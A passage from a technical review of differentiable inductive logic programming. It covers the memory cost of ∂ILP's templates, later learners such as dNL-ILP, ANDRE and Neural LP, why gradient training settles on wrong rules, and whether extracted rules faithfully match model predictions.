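| 100 | 20,001 | 55,682,784 | 2,784,139,200 | 11 gigabytes |

The second cost grows with the cube of the number of constants, C, because each two-place predicate contributes C² atoms and Z can take C values for each atom. Ten times as many constants need about a thousand times as much memory. For the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, the formula gives 34 million gigabytes, even with only two relations.

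Some of this memory use looks avoidable. The second formula counts separate arrays for every pair, but the 464 pairs contain only 66 different rules. Storing the arrays once per rule would reduce memory use from 11 gigabytes to 1.6, although it would still grow cubically.

The same arithmetic explains why ∂ILP allows at most two arguments per predicate. With 100 constants, a predicate with three arguments has a million ground atoms. If both predicates in the example had three, the second formula would give 1.1 terabytes. A second extra variable in the rule body would also multiply the memory required by C.

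Background relations also increase memory use, because they add candidate rules. The chain's two templates generate 8 and 58 rules. With one more two-place relation, they would generate 30 and 99, which makes 2,970 pairs.

### How much a template gives away

One objection to templates is that the person who writes them may already have solved the hard part of the problem. Evans and Grefenstette largely accept this. They call the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included", but argue that ∂ILP's templates reveal less than those of other systems. They compare ∂ILP with Metagol, whose templates are called metarules, on the version of "even" that needs succ2.

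| Rule to learn | ∂ILP's template | Metagol's metarule |
|---|---|---|
| even(X) ← zero(X) | No extra variable, background predicates only | P(A) ← Q(A) |
| even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y, X) | One extra variable, at least one learned predicate | P(A) ← Q(B, A), P(B) |
| succ2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y) | One extra variable, background predicates only | P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), Q(C, B) |

∂ILP's three templates generate 3, 38 and 39 rules, so there are 3 × 38 × 39 = 4,446 possible programs. Metagol has at most 8 if it uses each metarule once, in the roles shown. It then only has to choose a predicate for each Q, and two predicates have the right number of arguments each time.

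Writing ∂ILP's template still requires knowing a lot about the solution in advance: the task needs exactly one invented predicate, this predicate has two arguments, and a single non-recursive rule defines it.

Evans and Grefenstette therefore tried searching over templates automatically, starting with the simplest. They numbered the templates with Cantor's pairing function, which gives every pair of whole numbers a unique number. For example, (0, 0) becomes 0, (1, 0) becomes 1, and (0, 1) becomes 2. Applying the function repeatedly numbers longer lists, such as the settings of a whole template. They then ran many templates at once on a large cluster of machines. This avoided writing templates by hand, but they describe the computation as massive. The search may also have to try each template many times, because a suitable template can still fail. Only 10% of runs on the Fizz task succeeded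 with a suitable template.

### Searching for candidate rules first

Another remedy is to let the examples determine the candidates. Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, combined ∂ILP with the top-down search of traditional ILP. Their program starts with a very general rule, such as append(X, Y, Z) with no conditions, and makes it more specific by inserting a function symbol, inserting a constant, making two variables equal, or adding a body atom. It keeps the versions that derive the most positive examples and refines those further. The score doesn't count negative examples, so gradient descent must reject the rules that derive them.

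The system also supports function symbols, which let it represent lists. A function f can build the list [a, b] as f(a, f(b, ∗)), where ∗ marks the end. Because function symbols allow infinitely many ground atoms, the system works backwards from the examples to find the atoms it needs. For example, if s means "the next number", then s⁶(0) stands for six. Given the candidate rule even(s²(X)) ← even(X) and the example even(s⁶(0)), the system reaches even(s⁴(0)) and then even(s²(0)), and never has to store even(s⁵(0)). It needed 2,899 atoms for the task of appending one list to another.

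Shindo and colleagues also dropped the weights on pairs. The user chooses the number of rules, and each position in the program has its own softmax over all the candidates. For append, with three positions and 50 candidates, this takes 150 weights, while weighting every pair takes 2,500. A training step took 0.09 seconds instead of 5.18.

When training with separate weights got stuck in ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette blamed the maximum that combined the rules' conclusions, because it discards information. Shindo and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version:

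soft-or(x, y) = γ ln(e^(x/γ) + e^(y/γ))

With γ = 0.1, the smoothed maximum of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.61, and the smaller input still receives 12% of the gradient. But the experiments set γ to 0.00001, which makes the function practically identical to the maximum, so the smoothing can't explain why separate weights worked here. More likely, they worked because the search had already removed most of the bad candidates.

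The system learned programs for five tasks on numbers, lists and trees. This is the one for append, where [X|Y] is a list with first element X and remainder Y:

```
append([], X, X)
append(X, [], X)
append([X|Y], Z, [X|V]) ← append(Y, Z, V)
```

The last rule keeps X at the front and appends Z to the rest of the list. ∂ILP can't express this program, which uses both a three-place predicate and terms built from other terms. On the two tasks with deliberately wrong labels, the mean squared test error stayed below 0.05 when 10% of the labels were wrong.

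Working backwards from an example gives values only to the variables in a rule's head, so Shindo and colleagues assume that the body has no others. This new restriction excludes the grandparent rule, whose Z occurs only in the body. In all the experiments, rules had at most one body atom, and no task used an invented predicate. Shindo and colleagues give sorting as an example of a program that would need a better search.

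### Learning which atoms belong in a body

A learner can also give a weight to each atom that might appear in a rule's body, which avoids listing whole rules. For grandparent(X, Y) with one extra variable and the relations mother, father and grandparent, there are 17 possible body atoms. They can form 2¹⁷ = 131,072 different bodies, but a rule needs only 17 weights.

Payani and Fekri (2019) took this approach in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, which introduced dNL-ILP. Each atom has a membership weight m between 0 and 1. An atom with value x contributes 1 − m(1 − x) to the rule, and the rule's value is the product of these contributions. An atom with m = 1 contributes x, as an ordinary condition does, and an atom with m = 0 contributes 1, which has no effect. For example, if two atoms with values 1 and 0.9 have m = 1 and a false atom (x = 0) has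 m = 0.1, the rule's value is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training can raise the rule's value by lowering the false atom's weight.

The memberships have to start close to 0, because a product over many half-included false atoms has almost no gradient.

dNL-ILP keeps ∂ILP's repeated rounds of forward chaining, so it can learn recursive rules and invented predicates. Payani and Fekri reported better classification than earlier ILP systems on Mutagenesis, Cora and IMDb, the first and last of which are too large for ∂ILP. A person still has to decide how many variables and invented predicates are available, and dNL-ILP can't learn a program that needs more.

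In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) take a weighted sum of the atoms' values instead of multiplying them. The weights in each rule should sum to 1. If mother(X, Z) and father(Z, Y) each have weight 0.5, the sum is 1 when both are true and 0.5 when only one is. An S-shaped function centred on 1 separates the two cases.

Two extra terms in the loss replace the template by penalising badly formed rules. One requires every variable in the head to occur in the body. The other discourages extra variables that occur only once, because they link nothing together. After training, the program extracts rules at many thresholds, tests each one symbolically against the known facts, and keeps those whose conclusions are correct often enough.

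This learner solved 20 of 22 small benchmarks but ran out of memory on Husband and Uncle, which ∂ILP had solved. It first turns the facts into a table, with a column for each possible body atom and a row for each way of replacing the variables with constants. The table needs few columns, but each additional variable multiplies the number of rows. The learner also ran out of memory on Countries S3, where the rule has four variables and 272 constants can fill them in up to 272⁴, or about 5.5 billion, ways.

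Gao and colleagues also report perfect accuracy on six noisy tasks with 90% or 95% of the labels wrong. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they measure accuracy as the share of true test atoms that the rules derive, without penalising any false atoms they derive.

The learner has no negation or function symbols. Its invented predicates stand only for parts of a single rule's body, so they can't be recursive, unlike "path" in ∂ILP's solution to the Cyclic task.

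### Building formulas in layers

*Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts the weights on predicates in a layered network. Each unit uses softmax to choose two predicates from the layer below and combines them with a continuous "and" or "or". Other operations reorder arguments, add an unused argument, or remove an argument with "there exists" or "for all".

The network can build "grandparent" by extending parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y) to three arguments, joining them with "and", and removing Z with "there exists". "For all" allows formulas outside ∂ILP's language, such as "X has an edge to every point".

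The system solved all the ILP tasks that Zimmer and colleagues tried, and it succeeded from random starting points more often than earlier differentiable learners did. With reinforcement learning, it also learned readable formulas for choosing actions in tasks such as sorting.

Its memory use still rises steeply with the number of arguments. Even the grandparent construction uses a three-place predicate, which has a million values for 100 people. Like Neural LP, it also lacks true recursion. Its stack of layers is fixed, so it can follow paths only up to some maximum length.

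### Learners from 2026

*ANDRE* returns to weights on single atoms and adds negation. Each possible atom has three probabilities, p for including it, q for including its negation, and r for leaving it out. An atom with value b contributes the probabilistic sum of pb, q(1 − b) and r to the rule. If p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and r = 0.1, an atom with value 0.9 contributes 0.75 and an atom with value 0.2 contributes 0.30. Nine possible atoms allow 3⁹ = 19,683 rule bodies but need only 27 weights.

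The "and" of a rule is a softmin, a weighted average in which each input x has a weight proportional to e^(−βx), so small inputs count most. For inputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 10, the softmin is 0.202, close to the true minimum of 0.2, while the product is 0.144. The "or" is a matching softmax average. Replacing both operators with products lowered average test accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76.

The noise experiments used artificial data, in which each atom had a random value between 0 and 1 and a hidden formula determined the label. The only baseline was DFORL, a 2024 successor to Gao and colleagues' learner.

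| Rules in the hidden formula | Examples | Wrong labels | DFORL accuracy | ANDRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10–30% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 500 | 5–45% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5–25% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Across these tests, *ANDRE* recovered 9 of 14 hidden rules, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. DFORL did little better than guessing on the two harder formulas, which adds to the doubts about its predecessor's near-perfect results. However, the formulas contain no variables, so the experiment doesn't test whether ANDRE can find relational rules such as "grandparent" in noisy data. It also leaves out symbolic learners such as MaxSynth.

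On ten standard ILP tasks with clean labels, ANDRE and DFORL both found correct programs every time. The published table lists ∂ILP as failing on "even", but in Evans and Grefenstette's runs it always succeeded when the template had a one-place invented predicate. ANDRE builds its table of substitutions with Gao and colleagues' method, so extra variables take just as much memory. According to its paper, ANDRE may also struggle with deeply nested rules.

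Another way to save memory is to leave out the empty entries. On a chain of 100 points, the rule q(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), p(Z, Y) has a million combinations of X, Y and Z, but both body atoms are true in only 98 of them. ∂ILP's arrays have room for all million combinations. In *XLOG*, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) describe a logic engine for graphics processors that represents candidate rules as sparse bitmasks, which mark ground atoms with single bits. They write that this avoids the cubic growth.

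That claim has little experimental support so far. The differentiable ILP component is a beta version, and the company's rule-learning benchmarks don't use it. It may also have lost some tolerance of noise, because the engine accepts a rule only if it derives every positive training example and no negative one. A single wrong label could therefore block the correct rule. The language also rejects terms of unlimited size, which rules out programs over lists of arbitrary length.

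The benchmarks test another part of the engine, which scores pairs of relations as possible rule bodies. On annotated surveillance video, it learned to detect when two people are meeting, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.733. Hand-written rules had scored 0.735. But the learned score fell to 0 when Dubrovin and colleagues removed duplicated scenes from the dataset and kept related scenes together, because the rule that explained most of the meetings held in only one group of scenes.

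All these systems train from scratch on each new task. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) introduces the Neural Rule Inducer, which is trained on artificial true-or-false formulas and then proposes rules for new data without retraining. This is possible because it uses statistics about each condition instead of its name, such as how often the condition is true among positive and negative examples and which other conditions it occurs with.

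The earlier Lego example shows why such statistics can be enough. The one happy person is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego. Of the three unhappy people, one is a Lego builder and another enjoys Lego, but none meets both conditions, which suggests a rule that requires both. The same counts would suggest a rule of the same form if the conditions were about medical symptoms.

The Neural Rule Inducer outputs a list of alternative rules, each joining conditions or their negations with "and". These rules have no variables that link one object to another. To learn "grandparent", a program would first have to turn the family facts into a table of substitutions, which would take as much memory as before. The format also doesn't allow invented predicates or rules that reuse their own conclusions, so the inducer can't learn ∂ILP's programs for Fizz or Cyclic.

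## Why training often settles on the wrong rules

Even with a suitable template, ∂ILP learned the Fizz program in only 10% of runs. The program needs four rules, and getting three of them right does not help. If both rules for fizz and the rule for plus3 are correct, but the rule for plus2 adds 1 instead of 2, the recursion goes up in steps of 2 instead of 3. The table shows the error counts for the training numbers, 0 to 6.

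| Program | Derived as fizz | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| fizz(X) ← zero(X) only | 0 | 2 |
| With recursion in steps of 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| With recursion in steps of 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| With recursion in steps of 3 | 0, 3, 6 | 0 |

The program without recursion makes fewer errors than the one with three correct rules out of four. Gradient descent makes only small changes that reduce the error, so it can drop recursion before finding the correct recursive step. It then stays in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, though a better setting exists elsewhere.

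The gradient for a rule also depends on the probabilities of the rules it works with. The rule even(X) ← odd(Y), succ(Y, X) can derive even(2) only if another rule has derived odd(1). Suppose that each of these two rules has probability 0.01, that together they add the product, 0.0001, to the value of even(2), and that other candidates add 0.1. Doubling the first rule's probability raises the value only from 0.1001 to 0.1002. If the second rule had probability 0.5, the same change would add 0.005, fifty times as much. ∂ILP still learned this program from every starting point, but Fizz has a longer chain of such dependencies.

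### Islands of wrong answers

The problem is older than ∂ILP. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent with exact solvers at finding short programs and circuits from input-output examples. When the task was to find a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs, while one of the solvers found the circuit in 1.9 seconds.

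The longer paper, *TerpreT* (2016), isolates the difficulty in a puzzle. Some bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and every bit equals its neighbours. The answer is obviously that all the bits are 0. Gradient descent gives each unknown bit a probability of being 1 and tries to make neighbours agree. Part of the ring can get stuck like this:

```
0    0.5    1    1    0.5    0
```

Each bit at 0.5 lies between a 0 and a 1 and agrees with each neighbor half the time, so the chance of both agreements is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Moving the bit to 0.6 lowers this to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Lowering only one of the two 1s makes it disagree with the other, so the whole group of 1s would have to change together.

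A ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) of these traps, or more than 46,000 for 32 bits. Plain gradient descent solved the puzzle in every run with 4 bits, in 53% of runs with 8, in 14% with 16 and in none with 32. Added noise and careful tuning helped with rings of up to 64 bits, but nothing worked with 128.

### A shortcut that competes with the rule

Training can also go wrong because the NTP can often prove a fact without using a rule. De Jong and Sha give the example of proving HasSibling(emily) from a knowledge base that contains HasBrother(emily). The NTP has one untrained rule, B(X) ← A(X). Training should move B towards HasSibling and A towards HasBrother, which gives the rule that anyone with a brother has a sibling. But the NTP can also match HasSibling directly with HasBrother, as if they were near-synonyms.

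Suppose that the random starting vectors give these scores:

| Proof | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | HasSibling with HasBrother: 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rule | HasSibling with B: 0.35; A with HasBrother: 0.50 | 0.35 |

The query's score is the maximum, 0.40, so its loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. A small increase in the rule's score would leave the maximum at 0.40, so the rule's derivative is zero and the shortcut receives the whole gradient. With a step size of 0.1, HasSibling and HasBrother each move 0.1 closer to the other. Their distance falls from 0.916 to 0.716, and the shortcut's score rises to 0.49, then to 0.60 after another step. The rule's score may change slightly because HasSibling has moved, but A and B do not move. If the starting scores had been reversed, training would have improved the rule instead.

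The shortcut is wrong because similarity is symmetric. If Lucy has only a sister, the fact HasSibling(lucy) now gives HasBrother(lucy) a high score, and the randomly generated negative examples may rarely include that atom.

### Recovering planted rules

Real knowledge bases don't come with a list of the correct rules, so de Jong and Sha generated artificial ones. In the main experiments, each dataset had five predicates with random truth values, except that one predicate was always true when certain others were. The NTP received three copies of the correct rule template and had to find the predicates to fill them in. A run succeeded if at least one copy ended up closest to the correct predicates.

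They also measured how well the trained model ranked true facts above false ones, using only facts that the planted rule could predict. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the original NTP with a version that explores more proofs.

| Planted rule | Rule found, original | Rule found, exploring | Ranking, original | Ranking, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
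| One body atom, one-place predicates | 48% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| One body atom, two-place predicates | 58% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Two body atoms, one-place predicates | 4% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Two body atoms, two-place predicates | 2% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Three body atoms, one-place predicates | 2% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The original NTP almost never found a rule with more than one body atom, yet it ranked the facts far better than chance, so testing only its predictions would not have revealed the failure.

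Further experiments support the explanation that shortcuts crowd out rules. At the end of training, the best rule's score and the shortcut's score had a correlation of −0.85. The starting point also mattered a great deal. For planted rules with two body atoms, the success rate rose from 0% to 90% when de Jong and Sha halved the distance between the rule and the copy that began nearest to it. Using 50 copies instead of three helped much less, raising success from 62% to 90% on rules with one body atom but only from 0% to 6% on rules with two.

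The exploring version combines two changes. The first sorts the proofs by type, such as "one fact" or "a rule and two facts", and trains the best proof of each type. In the example, the loss becomes −ln 0.40 − ln 0.35, so both the shortcut and the rule improve. The second trains the best two proofs instead of one (three for the last row of the table). For rules with two body atoms and one-place predicates, either change alone reached only 14%, but both together reached 92%. The first change probably protects rules from shortcuts, and the second protects different versions of a rule from each other.

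Exploration only partly solves the problem. The 92% figure fell to 47% with two planted rules instead of one, and to 34% when the planted rule held only 70% of the time. None of the planted rules had an extra variable such as the Z in "grandparent", so the experiments do not show how well exploration works for chains.

### From weights on rules to weights on atoms

∂ILP weights pairs of rules because its first version, which weighted each rule separately, got stuck on harder tasks. That version averaged the conclusions of each template's candidate rules and then took the maximum of the two averages. Evans and Grefenstette blame the maximum for the problem. If one template gives an atom the value 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the second has no effect and receives no gradient. With weights on pairs, the program averages over complete definitions, so every pair that derives the atom contributes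 to its value. Weights on pairs can also record that two rules work well only together, which separate weights cannot do.

In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022) gave weights to single body atoms rather than whole rules. This saved memory, which they used for up to 150 learned predicates, far more than any task needs. Every learned predicate had the same general template of two rules, each with two body atoms and at most one extra variable.

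Using separate weights for each body atom's place requires far fewer weights than using one for each pair of rules. With 150 learned predicates, two background predicates and three variables, there are about 152 × 9 = 1,368 possible body atoms. These form about 940,000 possible rules and 880 billion pairs of rules for each predicate. A predicate has only four places for body atoms, so separate weights for each place require 4 × 1,368 = 5,472 weights per predicate.

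Purgał and colleagues also ran ∂ILP with the general template and only as many predicates as each task required. The table gives the percentage of runs that produced a program correct on new data, except in the last column, which gives the percentage correct on the training data.

| Task | ∂ILP, new data | Weights on atoms, new data | Weights on atoms, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70 | 92 | 92 |
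| Multiples of 3 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Multiples of 5 | out of memory | 61 | 61 |
| Y = X + 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Length of a list | 0 | 25 | 31 |
| X ≤ Y | 100 | 30 | 35 |
| Member of a list | 84 | 17 | 37 |
| Grandparent | 0 | 38 | 92 |
| Connectedness | 24 | 40 | 98 |
| Cyclic | 0 | 19 | 90 |

The new system did better on 13 of the 17 tasks. ∂ILP's scores of zero are partly due to the general template, since ∂ILP had solved Grandparent and Cyclic in nearly every run with templates written for those tasks. It also trained for 2,000 steps here instead of 6,000. ∂ILP did clearly better on X ≤ Y and Member, which need only one learned predicate. A single table then holds every possible program, and training can compare them all directly.

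Adding predicates raises the success rate by more than extra attempts alone would explain. On multiples of 6, the trained model got new numbers right in 0.02% of runs with three learned predicates, 0.13% with five and 65% with fifty. For a 65% chance of at least one success, the smaller models would need about 5,200 runs with three predicates or 800 with five. The 5,200 figure is rough because it is based on two successes in 10,000 runs. One possible reason for the difference is that a large model can use the same helpful predicate in many combinations, whereas each restart of a small model has to find the whole combination again.

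*TerpreT* had reported a similar effect. When gradient descent had to build a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, it succeeded in 36% of runs with two gates, the fewest possible, and in 60% with three. In a larger parameter space, a point that looks like a minimum often has some direction that still lowers the loss.

Extra predicates did little to help the system learn Y = X + 4. The program needs only two learned predicates, a step of 2 and a step of 4, but each has to link X and Y through a third variable, Z. A program for multiples of 5 needs more predicates, but it can cycle through one-place predicates, as with "even" and "odd". Purgał and colleagues suspect that the third variable blocks the gradient. Their system takes the maximum over all values of Z, so only one value receives a gradient at a time.

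### Whether restarts are enough

Evans and Grefenstette reply that getting stuck is not a serious problem, because one can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, 29 runs give a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance for other values of p.

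| Success rate per run | Runs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Even numbers with succ2 in ∂ILP |
| 10% | 29 | Fizz in ∂ILP |
| 4% | 74 | Y = X + 4 with 150 predicates |
| 0.13% | about 2,300 | Multiples of 6 with five predicates |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | Multiples of 6 with three predicates |

Runs can be done in parallel, so a few dozen are practical for tasks this small. But if a run takes an hour, 15,000 runs would occupy one machine for about 20 months. The success rate is also unknown in advance. After 100 failures, a person can't tell whether the template is wrong or the runs failed by chance, because a task with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

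Choosing the best run is a separate problem, because the run with the lowest training loss can still fail on new data. Evans and Grefenstette argue that it will work because ∂ILP can learn only general rules, but their own Buzz task is a counterexample, and the results with 150 predicates provide more. On Cyclic, 90% of runs fitted the training data but only 19% were right on new data, so a program that fits has about a one-in-five chance of being correct. Among 29 runs, about 26 would fit the training data equally well. At least one of the 29 would almost certainly be correct, but finding it would take labelled examples not used in training.

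Ties between programs that fit the labels equally well are sometimes harmless. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* studies how influence might spread through marriages among 15 families in Renaissance Florence. Each of 40 candidate rules carries influence from one particular family to another, which makes 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible programs, but these produce only 4,104 different sets of influenced families. Labels can't distinguish programs that produce the same set, but any of those programs will do. The paper's ∂ILP-style learner predicted essentially as well as an exact method that weighed all 4,104 sets, so gradient descent does not always get stuck.

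With general rules, programs that agree on one set of facts can disagree on another. On the three-point cycle, the correct recursive program derives all nine "connected" atoms, and so does this rule:

```
connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), edge(V, Y)
```

A rule for connected(X, Y) that requires only that some edge leaves X and some edge enters Y wrongly derives connected(c, b) on a chain from a to b to c to d. Training on several different graphs, as Evans and Grefenstette did where possible, removes some of the ties between rules that fit the training data equally well.

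For the NTP, a low loss is even weaker evidence of a correct rule. The NTP can also bring the loss on HasSibling(emily) close to zero by treating HasBrother and HasSibling as synonyms, so the run with the lowest loss may have learned no rule.

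## Whether the extracted rules match what the model computes

A trained differentiable logic system usually makes its predictions with weights or vectors, and a separate step converts these into rules that people can read. The extracted rules may therefore give different answers from the model.

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) defines rules as faithful to a model if they are both sound and complete for it. Rules are sound if, on any set of facts, the model predicts everything that one application of the rules derives. They are complete if, on any set of facts, one application of the rules derives everything the model predicts.

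Faithful rules can still be false. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, extracted this rule from a model of family relations:

```
sister(X, Y) ← daughter(X, Z), mother(Z, Y)
```

If Lisa is Marge's daughter and Marge is Lisa's mother, the extracted rule implies that Lisa is her own sister. The model makes the same mistake, so the extraction was faithful.

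Human readers usually check whether a rule is true rather than whether it matches what the model computes. The students in Sadeghian and colleagues' test looked for false rules. One of Neural LP's top rules was that a brother of Y is a son of Y. This is false, but it may describe the model accurately. Gao and colleagues use "sound" in a different sense, for rules whose conclusions are usually correct on the known facts.

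### Why added scores defeat ordinary rules

Suppose that a model suggests diagnoses and has learned one rule, with weight 0.3:

```
diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)
```

The model adds the scores of all paths and accepts a fact if the total is above 0.5. Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. Each contact gives a path worth 0.3, so diagnose(alice, flu) scores 0.6 and the model accepts it. If she had been in contact only with Bob, the score would be 0.3 and the model would reject it.

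The extracted rules don't explain Alice's diagnosis if the extraction step omits the rule, but if it includes the rule, they predict flu for everyone with a single infected contact, which the model does not.

No other Datalog program solves the problem. Suppose a program that doesn't mention Carol by name derives that Alice has flu from the facts about Bob and Carol. If we replace Carol with Bob throughout the facts, every rule that applied before still applies, because two variables in a Datalog rule may stand for the same person. The program therefore also derives that Alice has flu from the facts about Bob alone.

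The case is different if the two paths come from different rules. For example, Alice might score 0.3 for a contact with flu and 0.3 for a fever. A Datalog rule can require both conditions, but the original extraction programs for Neural LP and DRUM print only single chains, so their output leaves out this rule.

### Neural LP

Neural LP's extraction program prints every chain whose confidence, the product of its weights, exceeds a threshold. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the printed rules are sound if this threshold is at least as high as the model's threshold for accepting a fact. Neural LP has no negative weights, so if one path passes the model's threshold by itself, the other paths cannot lower the total. With a lower extraction threshold, the rules can be unsound.

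Other designs may lack even this guarantee. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) applies the same test to R-GCN, a neural network for graphs. In its experiments, R-GCN provably had no sound rules after standard training, even on ideal datasets.

Completeness is harder to achieve. Tena Cucala and colleagues used the renaming argument to prove that some Neural LP models have no faithful Datalog program, so a better extraction algorithm could not solve the problem. The existing algorithm can also miss a prediction that has only one path. Neural LP can skip steps, so it can apply the same one-atom rule at step 1 or at step 2. If each option has weight 0.3, the model adds them to get 0.6, but the extraction algorithm compares each 0.3 with the threshold separately and misses the prediction if the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6.

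Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmarks from three knowledge graphs and extracted rules at the model's own threshold. The rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted on the benchmarks from FB15k-237 and NELL-995, and typically 5% to 30% on those from WN18RR. One reason is that few rules pass a threshold of 0.01, because the weight of a three-atom chain is the product of seven numbers, three for relations and four for memory. If each number is 0.5, the product is about 0.008.

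Their remedy, max-Neural-LP, takes the maximum wherever Neural LP adds. Alice then scores 0.3 no matter how many flu patients she has met. A fact passes the threshold only if at least one chain passes it on its own, so the existing extraction program produces a faithful set of rules.

Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, although it classified a smaller share of facts correctly on three. This is weak evidence that adding scores is unnecessary, because both models did badly. On every benchmark, both had F1 scores below the 66.7% that accepting every fact would have given, since the tests contained equal numbers of true and false facts.

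### DRUM and rules that count

DRUM also adds path scores, and its ordinary printed rules derived less than 7% of the model's predictions in Wang and colleagues' tests. They therefore extended the rule language with inequalities, which allow a rule to count:

```
diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y),
                 contact(X, W), diagnose(W, Y), Z ≠ W
```

This rule requires two different infected contacts, exactly as the model in the example does. A rule never needs to count very high, because two paths of 0.3 together exceed 0.5 and further paths don't change the result. A rule can also combine different chains, such as one infected contact and one symptom.

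Wang and colleagues proved that rules of this kind can represent any DRUM model faithfully, but their algorithm has to consider every combination of chains and counts. The Family dataset has 12 relations, which together with their inverses form 24² = 576 chains of two atoms. If a rule can require each chain zero, one or two times, there are 3⁵⁷⁶ combinations, a number with 275 digits.

A method that needs less computation extracts rules for one fixed set of facts. For each prediction, the program collects the paths between the two entities and prints a rule that requires enough of them. These rules are sound on any data and derive every prediction on the chosen facts, but they may miss predictions when the facts change. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues caution that the rules can have many body atoms, which makes them hard to interpret.

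SMDRUM, a simplified version of DRUM, still adds the results of DRUM's matrix products but takes the maximum inside each one, so it can combine different chains but cannot count matches of the same chain. Faithful extraction still takes exponential time. MMDRUM, a further simplification, takes the maximum everywhere, so single chains describe it exactly, and extraction again took less than three minutes. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged where a row covers several benchmarks.

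| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, four versions | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995, versions 2 to 4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| WN18RR, four versions | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

How much performance is lost to exact extraction depends on the dataset. MMDRUM lost almost nothing on seven of the benchmarks and beat DRUM on Family, but it lost about 10 points on WN18RR and more than 50 on the first version of NELL-995. SMDRUM recovered most of that last loss, so on that dataset the model mainly needed to combine different chains rather than count matches of one chain.

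### Cutting off small weights

∂ILP's cut-off at a probability of 0.1 can also cause mismatches, because it can remove rules that together decide a prediction. Suppose that one pair of rules has probability 0.35 and thirteen other pairs have 0.05 each. After one round, an atom that all thirteen derive but the first pair does not has the value 0.65, and an atom that only the first pair derives has the value 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts the first atom and rejects the second. The printed program contains only the first pair, so it rejects the first atom and accepts the second.

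*DiPRL* (2026) analyses this step for learned programs that choose actions. The change in performance depends on how much weight the cut removes (0.65 in this example) and how much the removed parts differ in value from those that remain. DiPRL therefore concentrates the weights during training. *ANDRE* adds a training penalty that pushes its weights towards discrete values.

Such penalties do not always work. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, studied networks of soft "and" and "or" units that learn rules without variables. Even when trained with such a penalty, the units often kept weights of different sizes that no single rule could represent.

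In one example, an "and" unit has five conditions: a1, a2, a3 and a5 must be false, and a4 must be true. The unit scores 6 if all five hold, and it counts as true if its score is above 0. The conditions on a1 and a5 have weight 6, and the score drops by 12 for each one that fails. The other three have weight 2, and the score drops by 4 for each one that fails. The unit therefore still counts as true if one of the three weaker conditions fails, but not if two do.

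When a1 and a5 are both false, the unit accepts four of the eight possible combinations of a2, a3 and a4. A low cut-off keeps all five conditions, so the printed rule accepts only one combination. The rule accepts all eight if a higher cut-off drops the three weaker conditions. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) discusses a stricter kind of unit that would be closer to ordinary logic but is harder to train.

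Baugh and colleagues instead replace the unit with three rules that together match it exactly. Each rule leaves out one of the weaker conditions. On a mushroom dataset, the method reduced the loss in F1 score from 0.316 to 0.029, and it lost less than a simple cut-off on nine of ten datasets. The method is exact only for "and" units whose inputs are strictly true or false, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

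### GLIDR's extraction test

For each pair of variables in a rule, GLIDR's extraction program takes the relations with the highest weights until their total reaches 0.25. If "aunt" and "uncle" each have weight 0.2 and all other relations have less, the program keeps both and joins them with "or". This is how it produced the following rule:

```
niece(X, Y) ← niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z)
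```

The rule works only for uncles because its last condition requires Y to be somebody's brother, even though the "or" appears to cover both aunts and uncles. *GLIDR* suggests that the model ended up between two rules.

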